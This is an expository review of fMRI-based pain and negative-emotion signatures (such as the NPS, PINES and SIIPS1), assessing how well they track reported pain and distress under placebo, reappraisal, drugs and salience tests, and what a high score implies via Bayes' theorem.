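If placebos change only what people say, the unchanged NPS score was accurate. Participants who have heard about a wonderful painkiller may report less pain out of politeness. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues think this is unlikely, because SIIPS1 scores fell too, and fell no more in people who expected more from the cream. But Woo's team trained SIIPS1 on ratings, so it may partly reflect how people choose a number, and a fall in it can't prove that they felt less pain. A stronger objection to the politeness explanation is that we trust the NPS because it matches people's reports. When the two disagree, we need an independent reason to believe the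 score over the person, and these studies don't provide one.

### Rethinking pain

People can also change their pain deliberately. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, applied heat at six temperatures to the forearms of 33 people. During parts of the experiment, participants used mental imagery and silent self-talk to make the heat feel worse or milder. Their pain ratings rose or fell as intended, at both low and high temperatures.

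The NPS score rose steeply with temperature but was practically the same whether people were trying to increase their pain or reduce it. The nucleus accumbens did not respond to temperature, but it became more active when people tried to reduce their pain and less active when they tried to increase it. A pathway linking it to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accounted for part of the effect of these efforts on pain ratings.

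The scans detected an effect of rethinking in another part of the brain but not in the NPS. This is stronger evidence for separate components than the negative NPS result alone, which could have meant that the scanner was too insensitive to detect any effect of rethinking. The researchers also argue that the change in ratings was more than a reporting bias, because animal experiments show that the nucleus accumbens influences behaviour in response to pain. Still, with 33 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the NPS.

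### An anti-inflammatory drug

Naproxen, a common anti-inflammatory drug, works at least partly by reducing the signals that inflamed tissue sends to the brain, so it should affect the signature differently from a placebo. López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues (2022), in *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, reanalysed a trial in which 23 patients with knee arthritis had three scanning sessions, one after taking naproxen, one after a placebo pill and one after taking nothing. In each session, the researchers pressed repeatedly on the patient's more painful knee.

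Average pain ratings out of 10 were 7.0 with no treatment, 6.8 with the placebo and 6.2 with naproxen. The NPS score was lower with naproxen than with the placebo, while SIIPS1 did not change. We would expect this if the NPS tracks signals from the body. The strong opioid remifentanil had also lowered the NPS score in healthy volunteers.

However, the average NPS scores were 2.11 with no treatment, 2.47 with the placebo and 2.05 with naproxen. Naproxen therefore looks effective mainly because the score was unusually high with the placebo. Compared with no treatment, the drug lowered ratings by 0.8 points but had no detectable effect on the score. The trial was small, and López-Solà and colleagues say it may have lacked the power to detect a difference. They also found no correlation between patients' scores and their ratings, so the score did not show which patients were in more pain.

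The table compares these experiments by effect size, meaning the change relative to the usual spread of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Comparison | Study | Reported pain | NPS | SIIPS1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo or control cream, heat | Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | Fell (0.53) | No effect | Fell (0.19) |
| Placebo or control cream, pressure | Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | Fell (0.34) | No effect | Fell (0.15) |
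| Trying to reduce or increase pain | Woo and colleagues, 2015 | Lower when reducing | No effect found | Not tested |
| Naproxen or placebo pill | López-Solà and colleagues | Fell (0.45) | Fell (0.34) | No effect found |
| Naproxen or no treatment | López-Solà and colleagues | Fell (0.64) | No effect found | No effect found |

If we accept what the participants reported, a treatment can relieve suffering without changing the NPS score. A drug company that judged treatments by the NPS alone might therefore reject one that patients would be glad to have. Suffering can also rise without a detectable change in the score, as it did in people who made their pain worse by thinking about it differently.

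Adding SIIPS1 helps only a little. Its response changed with the placebo creams, but not when naproxen lowered patients' pain ratings. Woo and colleagues put the "1" in its name because they expected other patterns to explain other psychological influences on pain.

### Pain that shows on the face

Facial expression is another sign of pain, and an important one when people can't speak. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* tested whether four existing signatures could predict volunteers' facial expressions from brain scans taken during painful heat. Researchers filmed the volunteers' faces and scored the strength and frequency of movements typical of pain. The four signatures were the NPS, SIIPS1, one that predicts how unpleasant heat pain feels, and one based on how much money people would give up to avoid pain.

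None of them could predict facial expression. Their correlations with it ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. The researchers' own facial-expression signature reached a correlation of 0.54 on scans left out of its training. A model that used only the primary motor cortex predicted expressions less well, so the signature was not just detecting the brain's commands to the facial muscles. But it underestimated the strongest expressions, and the researchers have yet to test whether it also responds to faked grimaces or to expressions of emotion.

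The new signature is seriously limited as a measure of pain because it misses pain that doesn't show on the face. When painful heat produced no visible expression, the score was no higher than during harmless warmth. Someone who keeps a straight face while in pain would score as if they felt no pain, though their NPS score might be high. Researchers who want to measure pain in people who can't speak therefore have to decide which sign of pain to predict, because a signature trained on one may be useless for another.

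### Ongoing and chronic pain

All the signatures so far depend on a stimulus that researchers can turn on and off. They can't do this with the pain of most people who need help. That pain may last for hours or years, often with no pain-free state for comparison.

One solution is to measure functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity in different brain regions rises and falls together over several minutes. Researchers used these measurements to build the tonic pain signature (ToPS), where "tonic" means sustained. They trained it on people in pain from capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, which causes pain that lasts for many minutes. Researchers can use a model of this kind to score someone with back pain without pressing on their back.

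Studies of chronic pain usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This comparison resembles the forced-choice test but is harder because the two scans come from different people.

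*BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the capsaicin data to test AI agents that do neuroscience research. The agents had to train a signature from the 38,781 pairwise connections among 279 brain regions. A grading program then applied each signature to people with back pain. It measured how well the scores matched the severity of their pain, and how well they distinguished patients from healthy people in Japan and the UK.

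The program combined these results into a score from 0 to 1. Across 14 runs with different AI models and tools, the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. The score mixes correlations with AUCs, so 0.56 does not mean that a signature classified 56% of patients correctly. But the range shows that how the same scans are analysed can considerably affect how well a signature carries over from capsaicin pain to back pain.

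Another approach is to train on chronic pain directly, which takes far more participants. Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions*, used the UK Biobank, a health database with nearly half a million participants, about 48,000 of whom had returned for brain and bone scans. Models based on brain connectivity detected fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue syndrome and widespread pain with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in people with and without a condition, an AUC of 0.65 means the best single cut-off would misclassify about 39% of each group.

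The researchers combined the three conditions into a single connectivity signature and tested both it and ToPS on 250 people from other studies. Both distinguished chronic pain patients from pain-free people fairly well when limited to their most important connections. The new signature's accuracy depended less than ToPS's on the number of connections included.

Results were worse for predicting whether people reported chronic pain of any cause. Models using brain scans, bone scans, blood tests or genes had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.59. Brain scans were much better at detecting multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the brain and often causes pain, with an AUC of 0.87. Timing may explain some of the difference, since participants reported pain that had lasted at least three months, while a scan captures only a few minutes.

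Information about mood, sleep, stress and social circumstances predicted chronic pain much better than the scans did, with AUCs above 0.70 for every part of the body and 0.92 for pain all over. The comparison favors this information a little, because much of it is self-reported, as pain is, and poor sleep or low mood can result from pain as well as contribute to it. But the same gap appeared among people with the same diagnosis. For each condition, the best biological measure explained at most 6% of the variation in how many parts of the body hurt, while the psychological and social measures explained between 7% and 28%.

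## Decoders of negative emotion

A measure of distress would have to respond to fear, disgust, sadness and other bad feelings as well as pain. Researchers have built signatures for these feelings, which they often call decoders, and have tested whether the decoders' scores still follow people's feelings when circumstances change.

### A signature trained on photographs

The best-known decoder of negative emotion is the Picture Induced Negative Emotion Signature (PINES). To build it, Chang and colleagues scanned 182 adults from the Pittsburgh area as they looked at 15 unpleasant and 15 neutral photographs. Ten of the unpleasant ones showed illness or injury, and the rest showed acts of aggression, members of a hate group, a transport accident and human waste. The neutral ones showed objects and ordinary scenes. Each photograph appeared for 7 seconds, and participants then rated how negative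 they felt, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (strongly negative).

The researchers averaged each person's brain activity at each rating, which produced up to five maps per person. They trained the signature on 121 people with the method used to develop the NPS, and kept the other 61 for a final test.

In a forced-choice test, photographs rated 5 scored higher than those rated 1 in every participant who had used both ratings, and higher than those rated 3 in 91% of participants. A threshold test distinguished photographs rated 5 from those rated 1 with about 94% accuracy, though the researchers chose the threshold using the same data. The correlation between a person's scores and ratings averaged 0.92.

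Averaging helped, as it did with pain. When the researchers scored one photograph at a time in the training group, leaving out each person in turn, the correlation was 0.66. Separate signatures trained on each person's own scans did worse, at 0.54. They avoid the problem that brains differ, but one person provides so few scans that the weights are very noisy.

The meaning of the ratings is less clear. Sicorello, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation*, point out that participants may partly rate how unpleasant a photograph is instead of how they feel. A surgeon might rate a picture of a wound a 5 while feeling very little. If many participants did this, PINES would partly predict how unpleasant a picture is.

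The results for individual photographs fit either reading. Across all 30, the average score correlated with the average rating at 0.95, but much of that reflects the large gap between unpleasant and neutral photographs. Among the 15 unpleasant ones, the correlation was 0.67. Chang and colleagues also retrained PINES without the occipital lobe, which contains the main visual areas, and it worked almost as well, so PINES doesn't depend on simple visual features. However, areas outside that lobe also help people recognise bodies and faces.

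PINES can't identify which bad feeling someone has. Its scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with other people's ratings of how sad, angry, disgusted and afraid the same photographs made them. But photographs that rated highly for one of these emotions tended to rate highly for all four, so the experiment couldn't separate the emotions.

The researchers grouped the most reliable parts of PINES into nine networks and removed each in turn from the calculation. Accuracy in separating ratings of 5 from ratings of 1 never fell below 85%, and it was 91.5% without the network that included the amygdala and part of the insula. This makes PINES robust, but it also means that the rest of the brain might still produce a high score if a network essential to the feeling stopped working.

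### Emotional distress and the pain signature

Chang and colleagues then compared PINES with the NPS by applying both to the photograph scans and to scans of 28 other people feeling painful heat at three temperatures. PINES distinguished strong negative emotion from strong pain with 93% accuracy, and the NPS with 89%.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the scans differed in many ways besides the feeling. One group looked at photographs, while the other had something hot on an arm or foot. One small part of PINES, covering areas involved in touch and movement, distinguished the two groups as well as the whole signature did.

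The signatures' responses to different amounts of pain or emotion are more informative. PINES was close to chance at distinguishing high pain from low pain (61%). Within the insula and the anterior cingulate, which respond to both pain and unpleasant pictures, the two signatures' weights were uncorrelated. However, the separation may be incomplete, because PINES scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with pain ratings. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three temperatures per person.

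The NPS tended to fall as people felt worse about the photographs, with an average correlation of −0.35, but it did not fall steadily. Scores were highest when people felt neutral. Someone using the NPS to guess whether a photograph had upset a person strongly or not at all would be wrong about 70% of the time.

Heartbroken volunteers in the NPS experiments felt terrible without a higher pain score, and the score can even fall when people view the photographs. A low NPS score is therefore no evidence that someone is free of emotional suffering.

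### A common pattern for unpleasant experiences

The NPS and PINES each respond to one kind of unpleasantness, but there might also be a pattern of brain activity common to everything that feels bad. Researchers looked for one in a 2022 study of 55 healthy volunteers. In the scanner, the volunteers experienced painful heat, painful pressure, the sound of a knife on a bottle, and unpleasant photographs, each at four intensities. After each of the 96 stimuli, they rated how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future.

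The researchers used partial least squares regression. Unlike the method behind the NPS and PINES, it uses the ratings from the start to find patterns of brain activity that rise and fall with them, and it can predict several outcomes at once.

The analysis had five outcomes, one for a common model and one for each of the four types of stimulus. Suppose someone rated a painfully hot stimulus 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For that scan, the target for the common and heat models would be 0.3, and the target for the pressure, sound and photograph models would be 0. Activity that accompanies every kind of unpleasantness therefore contributes mainly to the common model, and activity that accompanies only painful heat contributes mainly to the heat model.

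The researchers tested the models first on volunteers left out of the training, then on 401 people from five other studies. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings. It also shows how much of the variation in ratings could be explained only by the common model, only by the specific model, or by either.

| Stimulus | Common model | Specific model | Common only | Specific only | Either | Common model, new studies |
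|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 0.66 | 0.60 | 31% | 23% | 32% | 0.55 |
| Painful pressure | 0.43 | 0.25 | 33% | 34% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Knife on bottle | 0.31 | 0.38 | 34% | 29% | 5% | 0.33 and 0.13 |
| Unpleasant photographs | 0.49 | 0.64 | 21% | 32% | 25% | 0.32 |

The correlations support the idea of a common pattern, though a fairly weak one outside painful heat. The researchers concluded from the percentages that common and specific activity contribute about equally to how bad an experience is. But the percentages are suspiciously high. For the knife sound, two models with correlations of 0.31 and 0.38 together supposedly explained 68% of the variation.

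The likely reason is that the calculation used very little data, apparently only four average ratings per person for each type of stimulus, one for each intensity. Two columns of random numbers would, on average, explain two-thirds of the variation in four ratings, and each column would seem to explain a third by itself. The results for the knife sound match these figures almost exactly. The correlations don't have this problem, because chance correlations are negative as often as positive and average out to zero.

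In the new studies, the common model responded to unpleasant photographs but not to pleasant ones, and to painful heat but not to warmth, so strong feeling alone is not enough to raise its score. But in a group of 32 people, neither the common model nor the model for unpleasant sounds predicted how unpleasant they found recordings of crying and gunshots (correlations of −0.07 and −0.01). Crying upsets people because of what it means, and most emotional distress outside a laboratory is more like this than like the reaction to the sound of a knife on a bottle, which is unpleasant regardless of its meaning.

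The rating question also limits what the model can show, because it was about avoiding the experience in future and not about how the person felt at the time. People sometimes want to repeat an experience that felt bad, as when someone is miserable at a friend's funeral but would still want to attend another. Asking about avoidance is reasonable if Graham is right that suffering depends on aversion. In practice, avoidance and unpleasantness overlap, at least for heat, since the model still predicted people's ratings when another study asked how unpleasant the heat was.

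### Trying to feel better

If a decoder measures how bad people feel, its score should fall when they feel better about the same picture. People can feel better through reappraisal, which means changing how they think about something to reduce its emotional effect. Participants in the PINES experiment reappraised some photographs, but Chang and colleagues used only the trials in which people simply looked.

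Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, tested PINES on reappraisal as part of a project covering 40 datasets and 2,175 people. They applied decoders to the four largest datasets, but one of these had supplied the training data for PINES, so the PINES result comes from the other three, with 550 people. As expected, the score was 0.69 standard deviations higher when people looked at unpleasant pictures than when they looked at neutral ones. It rose by another 0.15 when they reappraised the unpleasant pictures.

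The further rise is small, and some of it may be due to the largest of the three studies. In that study, of 235 people, other brain measures responded very differently to reappraisal. Leaving it out of a separate analysis reduced the effect of reappraisal on a network of control regions from 0.37 to 0.08. But even an unchanged PINES score would be a problem if people really felt better.

Photographs might be too artificial for a fair test. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, used video clips instead. They asked 59 people to react naturally to one set of unpleasant clips, reappraise a second set, and accept their feelings about a third without trying to change those feelings. On a nine-point scale, people felt less negative when they accepted their feelings than when they reacted naturally,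 and least negative when they reappraised.

Jiang and colleagues trained a new decoder, the naturalistic negative emotion signature (NNES), to distinguish unpleasant clips from neutral ones. They used a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the weights that best separate two sets of scans. Unlike PINES, the NNES was therefore not trained on differences in how bad people felt about the same kind of clip.

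In forced-choice tests, the NNES distinguished unpleasant from neutral clips in all 33 people in a new group. Although it was trained on moving images, it also worked for photographs, with 94% accuracy in a sample of 358 people and 82% in another of 45.

It was much worse at detecting relief. When Jiang and colleagues applied the NNES and PINES to the 33 new people, both were poor at distinguishing clips people had reacted to naturally from clips they had accepted or reappraised. Yet these people, too, had reported feeling considerably better when they used either strategy.

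The scans did contain information about what people were doing, since a separate decoder trained to detect reappraisal of the clips identified it with 88% accuracy in the new group. But detecting an attempt to feel better doesn't show that the attempt succeeded. Sicorello and colleagues tested this reappraisal decoder in their four large datasets and found that its score rose by 0.30 standard deviations when people reappraised unpleasant pictures, but fell by 0.41 when they simply looked at unpleasant pictures instead of neutral ones. The decoder evidently responds to the emotion as well as to the attempt to control it.

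PINES may have failed because people say they feel better when the researchers have asked them to, in which case the error was in the ratings. The mental work of reappraisal could also raise the score and hide the effect of feeling better. PINES gives positive weights to the upper inner part of the prefrontal cortex, and Jiang and colleagues found that both acceptance and reappraisal activate this area. Since no one in the PINES training data was reappraising, the algorithm could not learn to distinguish this activity from distress.

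These experiments can't show which explanation is right. The same problem arose with the NPS when people tried to think differently about painful heat. So for both pain and emotion, the signatures are least reliable as a check on self-report when people change how they think about an experience.

### Comparing one person with another

Most of these tests compare two states of the same person. In practice, we might want to know whether one person is more distressed than another, which is much harder.

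The 2021 study by Sicorello and colleagues tested this in 192 women, of whom 49 had borderline personality disorder, 62 had complex post-traumatic stress disorder and 81 were healthy. Both disorders often involve intense emotions that are hard to control. Each woman saw unpleasant and neutral pictures in one of three brain-imaging studies. The researchers applied PINES and seven decoders of more specific states, such as fear, anger and sadness, which another team had trained on people watching videos.

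PINES worked well within each person. Its score was 2.07 standard deviations higher for unpleasant pictures on average, but the effect depended on how the pictures appeared. It was 3.86 in a study that showed each picture for 6 seconds, and 1.23 in a study that showed the pictures for 1.5 seconds as distractions during a memory task.

But the women with emotional disorders did not respond more strongly than the healthy women. Their PINES response was 0.13 standard deviations smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 smaller to 0.11 larger. None of the decoders of specific emotions showed a clear difference either.

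The women with emotional disorders may have felt no worse than the others about these pictures, in which case the result is not a failure of PINES. None of the studies collected reports of the women's feelings immediately after each picture, and their ratings of the pictures after the session differed little between the groups. Photographs of strangers may not provoke the same reactions as an argument with a partner.

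Comparing people is also technically difficult. In two large picture studies, Sicorello and colleagues (2026) found that differences between people accounted for only 7% to 8% of the variation in ratings, but about 60% of the variation in activity in the amygdala and in regions involved in controlling emotion. The rest of the variation in ratings came from differences between trials within the same person.

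Much of that 60% may be unrelated to emotion. The same team found that people with a strong response in one part of the brain tended to have strong responses in the others, whether the task involved emotion, pain or concentration. Differences in people's blood vessels, which affect the fMRI signal, could produce this pattern. The figures are for average activity in brain regions, not for PINES scores. But a signature adds up the same signals, so someone with larger responses could score higher without feeling any worse.

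### Dread, grief, boredom and lasting misery

A photograph upsets people for a few seconds, but some of the worst suffering lasts for weeks and has no single stimulus. Chang and colleagues warned that PINES might not work for emotions that come from memories, rejection or stress. Of the emotions that the decoders described here detect, dread is the closest to distress without a stimulus, because people feel it before anything has happened.

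In *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025) studied 220 students as they waited for an electric shock paired with an unpleasant photograph and sound. In some trials, a countdown of about 19 seconds showed when the shock would come. In others, the numbers on the screen were random and the wait lasted between 9 and 30 seconds. Six of the 241 people originally recruited withdrew because of distress during scanning.

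The researchers used the 2022 model of negative affect to score successive parts of the wait. When the timing was uncertain, scores stayed high throughout. With a countdown, scores started high, dropped in the middle to about the level of the safe trials, and rose again just before the shock. The average score was higher when the timing was uncertain, which agrees with how people later said they had felt.

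Cornwell and colleagues did not ask for ratings during the wait, because asking might have changed how the students felt, so nobody knows whether their dread really eased in the middle of the countdown. The early peak could also partly reflect a reaction to the screen's sudden change of colour. The experiment is a promising use of the decoder, but it doesn't establish that the decoder can measure dread from moment to moment.

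Zhou and Becker (2025), in *Understanding human brain function in real-world environments*, review evidence that signatures based only on the level of brain activity do not follow changing feelings well. They failed to track changes in long-lasting pain from capsaicin, or in fear during horror films. Doing so also required information about how connections between brain regions varied over time. Zhou and Becker add that the amygdala, which often responds to frightening pictures, was not active during prolonged fear in a film study. A decoder trained on brief emotional stimuli may therefore rely on activity that fades while the feeling continues.

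Constant distress is also hard to detect because fMRI has no absolute zero. Researchers have to compare activity during one period with activity during another. Suppose someone scores 3 for unpleasant pictures and 1 for neutral ones, a difference of 2. If constant misery raises both scores by 1, the difference is still 2, so a decoder applied to that difference would miss the misery even if its weights were perfect.

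Of these decoders, the sadness decoder used by the 2021 team is the closest to one for grief. Its scores were 0.23 standard deviations lower for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, when they should have been higher. Sicorello and colleagues had no explanation for this. The decoder may measure how likely sadness is compared with other emotions, so pictures that mainly cause fear or anger could lower its score. Feeling sad about a picture is also very different from losing someone you love.

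There is slightly more evidence about lasting low mood. Sicorello and colleagues cite a study that scanned the brains of healthy university students at rest. Students who scored higher on a depression questionnaire tended to score higher on the sadness decoder. This method needs no upsetting stimulus, but a correlation among healthy students doesn't show that the decoder could identify a particular person who had been miserable for months.

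The developers did not test PINES, the common model or the NNES on boredom, and lying still in a scanner for long periods is boring. If researchers use those periods as the baseline, they subtract the boredom before calculating the score. A decoder used this way could not detect boredom in an emulated worker edited to concentrate for longer, although boredom would be one of the first feelings to check for in such a worker.

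## Whether a high score means pain

Researchers usually test a signature on people whose feelings they already know, and count how often the people in pain get a high score. Using a signature to check for pain requires inferring pain from a high score, which is called reverse inference. A signature can do well in experiments but still be a poor basis for that inference.

### From a score to a probability

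Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, cite a University of Oxford press release announcing that newborns experience pain in the same way as adults, because painful stimuli make their brains "light up" in a similar way. That follows only if nothing except pain produces this activity, which nobody could prove without testing every painless experience. We can only estimate how probable pain is, given the activity.

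To do this, we need to know how often the activity occurs without pain and how common pain is among the people we scan. Bayes' theorem combines the two. For a threshold test, it gives

probability of pain, given a high score = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are painful.

In the third NPS experiment, Wager and colleagues applied their original cut-off to new volunteers, and the test distinguished painful heat from warmth with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 78%. Suppose it is equally accurate in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are in pain. It flags 85 of those 100 and misses 15. It also flags 198 (22%) of the 900 people who are not in pain. Of the 283 people it flags, only 85 (30%) are in pain. Of the 717 it clears, 702 (98%) are free of pain, but so are 90% of the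 whole group.

Wager and colleagues report a much higher figure, with about 80% of flagged scans recorded during pain. Their base rate was 50%, because each volunteer contributed one map recorded during pain and one during warmth. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to other base rates, two of which come from the studies of anaesthetised and emergency patients. This is optimistic, because the test may work less well on patients than on healthy volunteers.

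| Group | Share in pain | Flagged people who are in pain | Cleared people who are not in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised patients, judging by hand squeezes | About 5% | 17% | 99% |
| The 1,000 people in the example | 10% | 30% | 98% |
| The NPS experiment | 50% | 79% | 84% |
| Emergency patients in Manchester | 72% | 91% | 67% |

A high score is weak evidence of pain where pain is rare, and a low score is weak evidence of its absence where pain is common. The estimates are also rough, with a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 67% to 89%. Across that range, the share of flagged people in the example who are in pain varies from 22% to 46%.

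If the test's errors were random, scanning the flagged people again would help. The second scan would flag about 72 of the 85 people in pain and 44 of the 198 others, so 62% of those flagged twice would be in pain. But people whose brains always produce a large signal would probably score high both times.

The same reasoning applies to activity in a single brain region. Mouraux and Iannetti describe an analysis of studies in the NeuroSynth database. In that analysis, a study that found activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate had a 12% probability of being about pain. It was just as likely to be about emotion or memory, and more likely to be about attention (19%).

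The 12% is low partly because few studies in the database are about pain. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2019) used a version in which 224 of 4,393 studies (5%) mentioned pain often. Although the two analyses classified studies differently, cingulate activity may roughly double the probability that a study is about pain, which makes it evidence of pain, but not strong evidence.

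In the example, the 22% false-alarm rate applies only to warmth. Other painless experiences could raise the score much more often, so we need to know what else the signature responds to.

### The salience objection

A painful stimulus nearly always grabs attention, but so does a slammed door. Mouraux and Iannetti argue that much of the brain activity researchers have linked to pain may reflect this salience. To separate pain from salience, researchers need to compare painful stimuli with painless ones that are equally salient, unpleasant and important to react to. For example, the sound of fingernails on a blackboard is painless but very unpleasant and hard to ignore.

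Several experiments have compared pain with harmless touches, sounds and lights. According to *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli*, Mouraux and colleagues found in 2011 that painful and painless stimuli activated similar regions. The signal there largely rose and fell with how salient people found a stimulus, whichever sense it affected.

Those early experiments each had fewer than 20 participants, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran one with 80, reported in *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses*. Participants received, in random order, laser pulses on the back of the hand, harmless electric pulses on the arm, tones, and flashes of a white disk. On average, they rated the intensity of each type between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 10. All four types activated parts of the thalamus, insula, cingulate cortex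 and prefrontal cortex. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* also reports that painful and painless stimuli activate roughly the same regions.

However, Zhang and colleagues also found parts of the insula, cingulate cortex and frontal lobes that responded more strongly to the laser than to any other stimulus. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* reports a similar preference in a region next to the insula. Salience can't explain the stronger response to the laser if equally intense stimuli are equally salient. But Zhang's participants rated only intensity, so the laser may have been more unpleasant or more salient.

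Researchers recording from single neurons can also easily mistake a response to threat for a response to pain. Mouraux and Iannetti describe a neuron in a monkey's brain that fired when researchers applied harmful heat to the animal's face but not when they applied various kinds of harmless touch. The neuron also fired vigorously when an object approached the face, especially if the object was new or threatening. Without that test, researchers would have classified the neuron as responding only to harmful stimuli.

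Researchers can also change salience without changing pain. When people receive three identical painful pulses one second apart, all three hurt equally, but the second and third are less surprising. The brain's electrical response, measured with scalp electrodes, is much smaller for the second and third pulses. Pain that builds slowly also produces a smaller response than equally intense pain that starts suddenly. A measure based on this response would miss some pain. The NPS uses the slower blood-oxygen signal, so it may not have the same problem.

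The original tests of the NPS didn't rule out the salience explanation. Mouraux and Iannetti point out that gentle warmth is much less salient than burning heat, and that a photo of an ex-partner is upsetting but doesn't stimulate the body. The NPS might therefore respond to any salient stimulus to the body, whether or not it hurts.

The NPS evidently doesn't respond to every kind of salience. Unpleasant photographs are usually more salient than neutral ones, yet in the PINES experiment, NPS scores tended to fall as people felt worse about the photographs. *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting* found a similar fall of 0.44 standard deviations in 30 healthy people, but not in 30 patients with lasting physical symptoms that no known disease explained.

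Wager and colleagues also argue that the NPS differs from a general salience signal because it includes regions devoted to bodily sensation. But a sudden, harmless blow to the arm would activate those regions too, so including them doesn't show that the NPS is specific to pain rather than to any salient stimulus to the body.

### Breathlessness and finger movement

Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, tested the NPS on two bodily experiences other than pain. The team included Tor Wager, first author of the paper that introduced the NPS.

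In one experiment, 40 healthy people lay in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than the scanner used to develop the NPS. The researchers showed them a warning shape on a screen, then made it hard for them to breathe in for up to 25 seconds at a time. Participants also tapped their right thumb against their fingers for 15 seconds at a time. In a second experiment, 19 people experienced breathlessness in a 3-tesla scanner, once with a saline drip and once with the opioid remifentanil.

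The table gives the average rise in the NPS score in standard deviations. The researchers compared breathlessness against easy breathing, waiting for breathlessness against seeing a shape that signalled easy breathing, and finger tapping against rest.

| Experience | 7 tesla | 3 tesla, saline | 3 tesla, remifentanil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for breathlessness | 0.81 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| Breathlessness | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
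| Finger tapping | 1.44 | Not tested | Not tested |

If the increases in score are normally distributed, about 93% of people scored higher while tapping their fingers than at rest, and about 82% scored higher while breathless than while breathing easily. For these people, a forced-choice test would have labelled tapping and breathlessness as the more painful states, although neither was painful.

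A higher threshold might work better than testing for a score above zero, because these scores could still be far below those for pain. Harrison and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't include a painful stimulus. Finger tapping scored 70 on average, but this can't be compared with the original cut-off of 1.40 because the scanner and analysis were different. The researchers conclude that a score above zero is not enough to identify pain, and recommend comparing responses to each experience with the same people's responses to several levels of pain.

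Salience doesn't explain the finger-tapping result very well, since tapping your fingers on request is neither startling nor threatening. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the NPS partly measures how the brain chooses and carries out actions, which people do when they tap their fingers, struggle for breath or try to escape pain. Upsetting photographs may score low because emotion also engages other brain systems, which makes the overall pattern less like the NPS. If so, the low scores for photographs are only weak evidence that the NPS is specific to pain.

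The result for breathlessness matters less if we want to detect distress of any kind. Participants in the second experiment rated breathlessness as much more unpleasant than easy breathing, so a high score would correctly indicate that something felt bad, even though it wasn't pain. This reasoning doesn't apply to a high score during finger tapping.

The opioid remifentanil seemed to lower the score during breathlessness, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The drug may therefore lower the score even when nothing hurts, so the earlier finding that it lowers the score during painful heat is weaker evidence that the NPS measures pain.

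The response in one part of the NPS, covering the upper back of the insula, did not rise in any of these conditions. This region receives signals of harm from the body. Harrison and colleagues propose that a test for pain could require a response there as well as a high overall score. But Mouraux and Iannetti cite electrical recordings from inside the human insula in which equally salient painful and painless stimuli produced similar responses even in this region. A sudden touch might therefore still count as pain under the proposed test.

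The same kind of recording also showed fast electrical rhythms during painful heat but not during equally salient touches, sounds and lights. Some activity in the insula may therefore distinguish pain very well but be hard to detect with fMRI, which cannot record such fast rhythms directly.

### Patterns that distinguish pain from touch

The evidence for the salience objection mostly concerns which regions are active. Supporters of signatures reply that the pattern of activity can differ between pain and touch even where the amount of activity doesn't. In *Issues in Pain Prediction*, a reply to a critique by Hu and Iannetti, Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2016) agreed that researchers need rules to avoid false conclusions when they use machine learning on pain scans.

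Liang, Mouraux, Iannetti and colleagues tested whether painful and painless stimuli produce different patterns of brain activity when they are equally salient or intense. They used scans of 14 people in Oxford, who had received painful laser pulses, harmless electric pulses, tones and flashes of light. They also used scans of 51 people in Tianjin, who had received only the laser and electric pulses. For the Oxford comparisons, they chose groups of 8 or 10 people who, on average, had found the painful and painless stimuli equally salient. In Tianjin, they paired each laser pulse with an electric pulse that the same person had rated within half a point of it for intensity.

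The researchers trained a support vector machine on brain regions chosen the same way as the NPS regions, plus the area that maps touch on the foot. Before testing it on scans from the other city, they removed differences in average signal strength so that the classification depended on the pattern. It distinguished pain from touch with 80% accuracy when trained on the Tianjin scans and tested on the Oxford scans, and with 69% accuracy when trained on the smaller Oxford set and tested on the Tianjin scans.

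No single region distinguished pain from touch in both sets of scans. The thalamus and insula, for example, did so in one set but not the other.

This is good evidence that fMRI picks up more than salience, and it comes partly from the researchers who raised the objection. But the algorithm may have detected heat instead of pain, because only the laser felt hot or activated the nerve pathway that carries signals of heat and harm up the spinal cord. Liang and colleagues also trained new weights instead of testing the NPS's, so their result shows that a signature could distinguish pain from equally intense touch, but not whether the NPS does.

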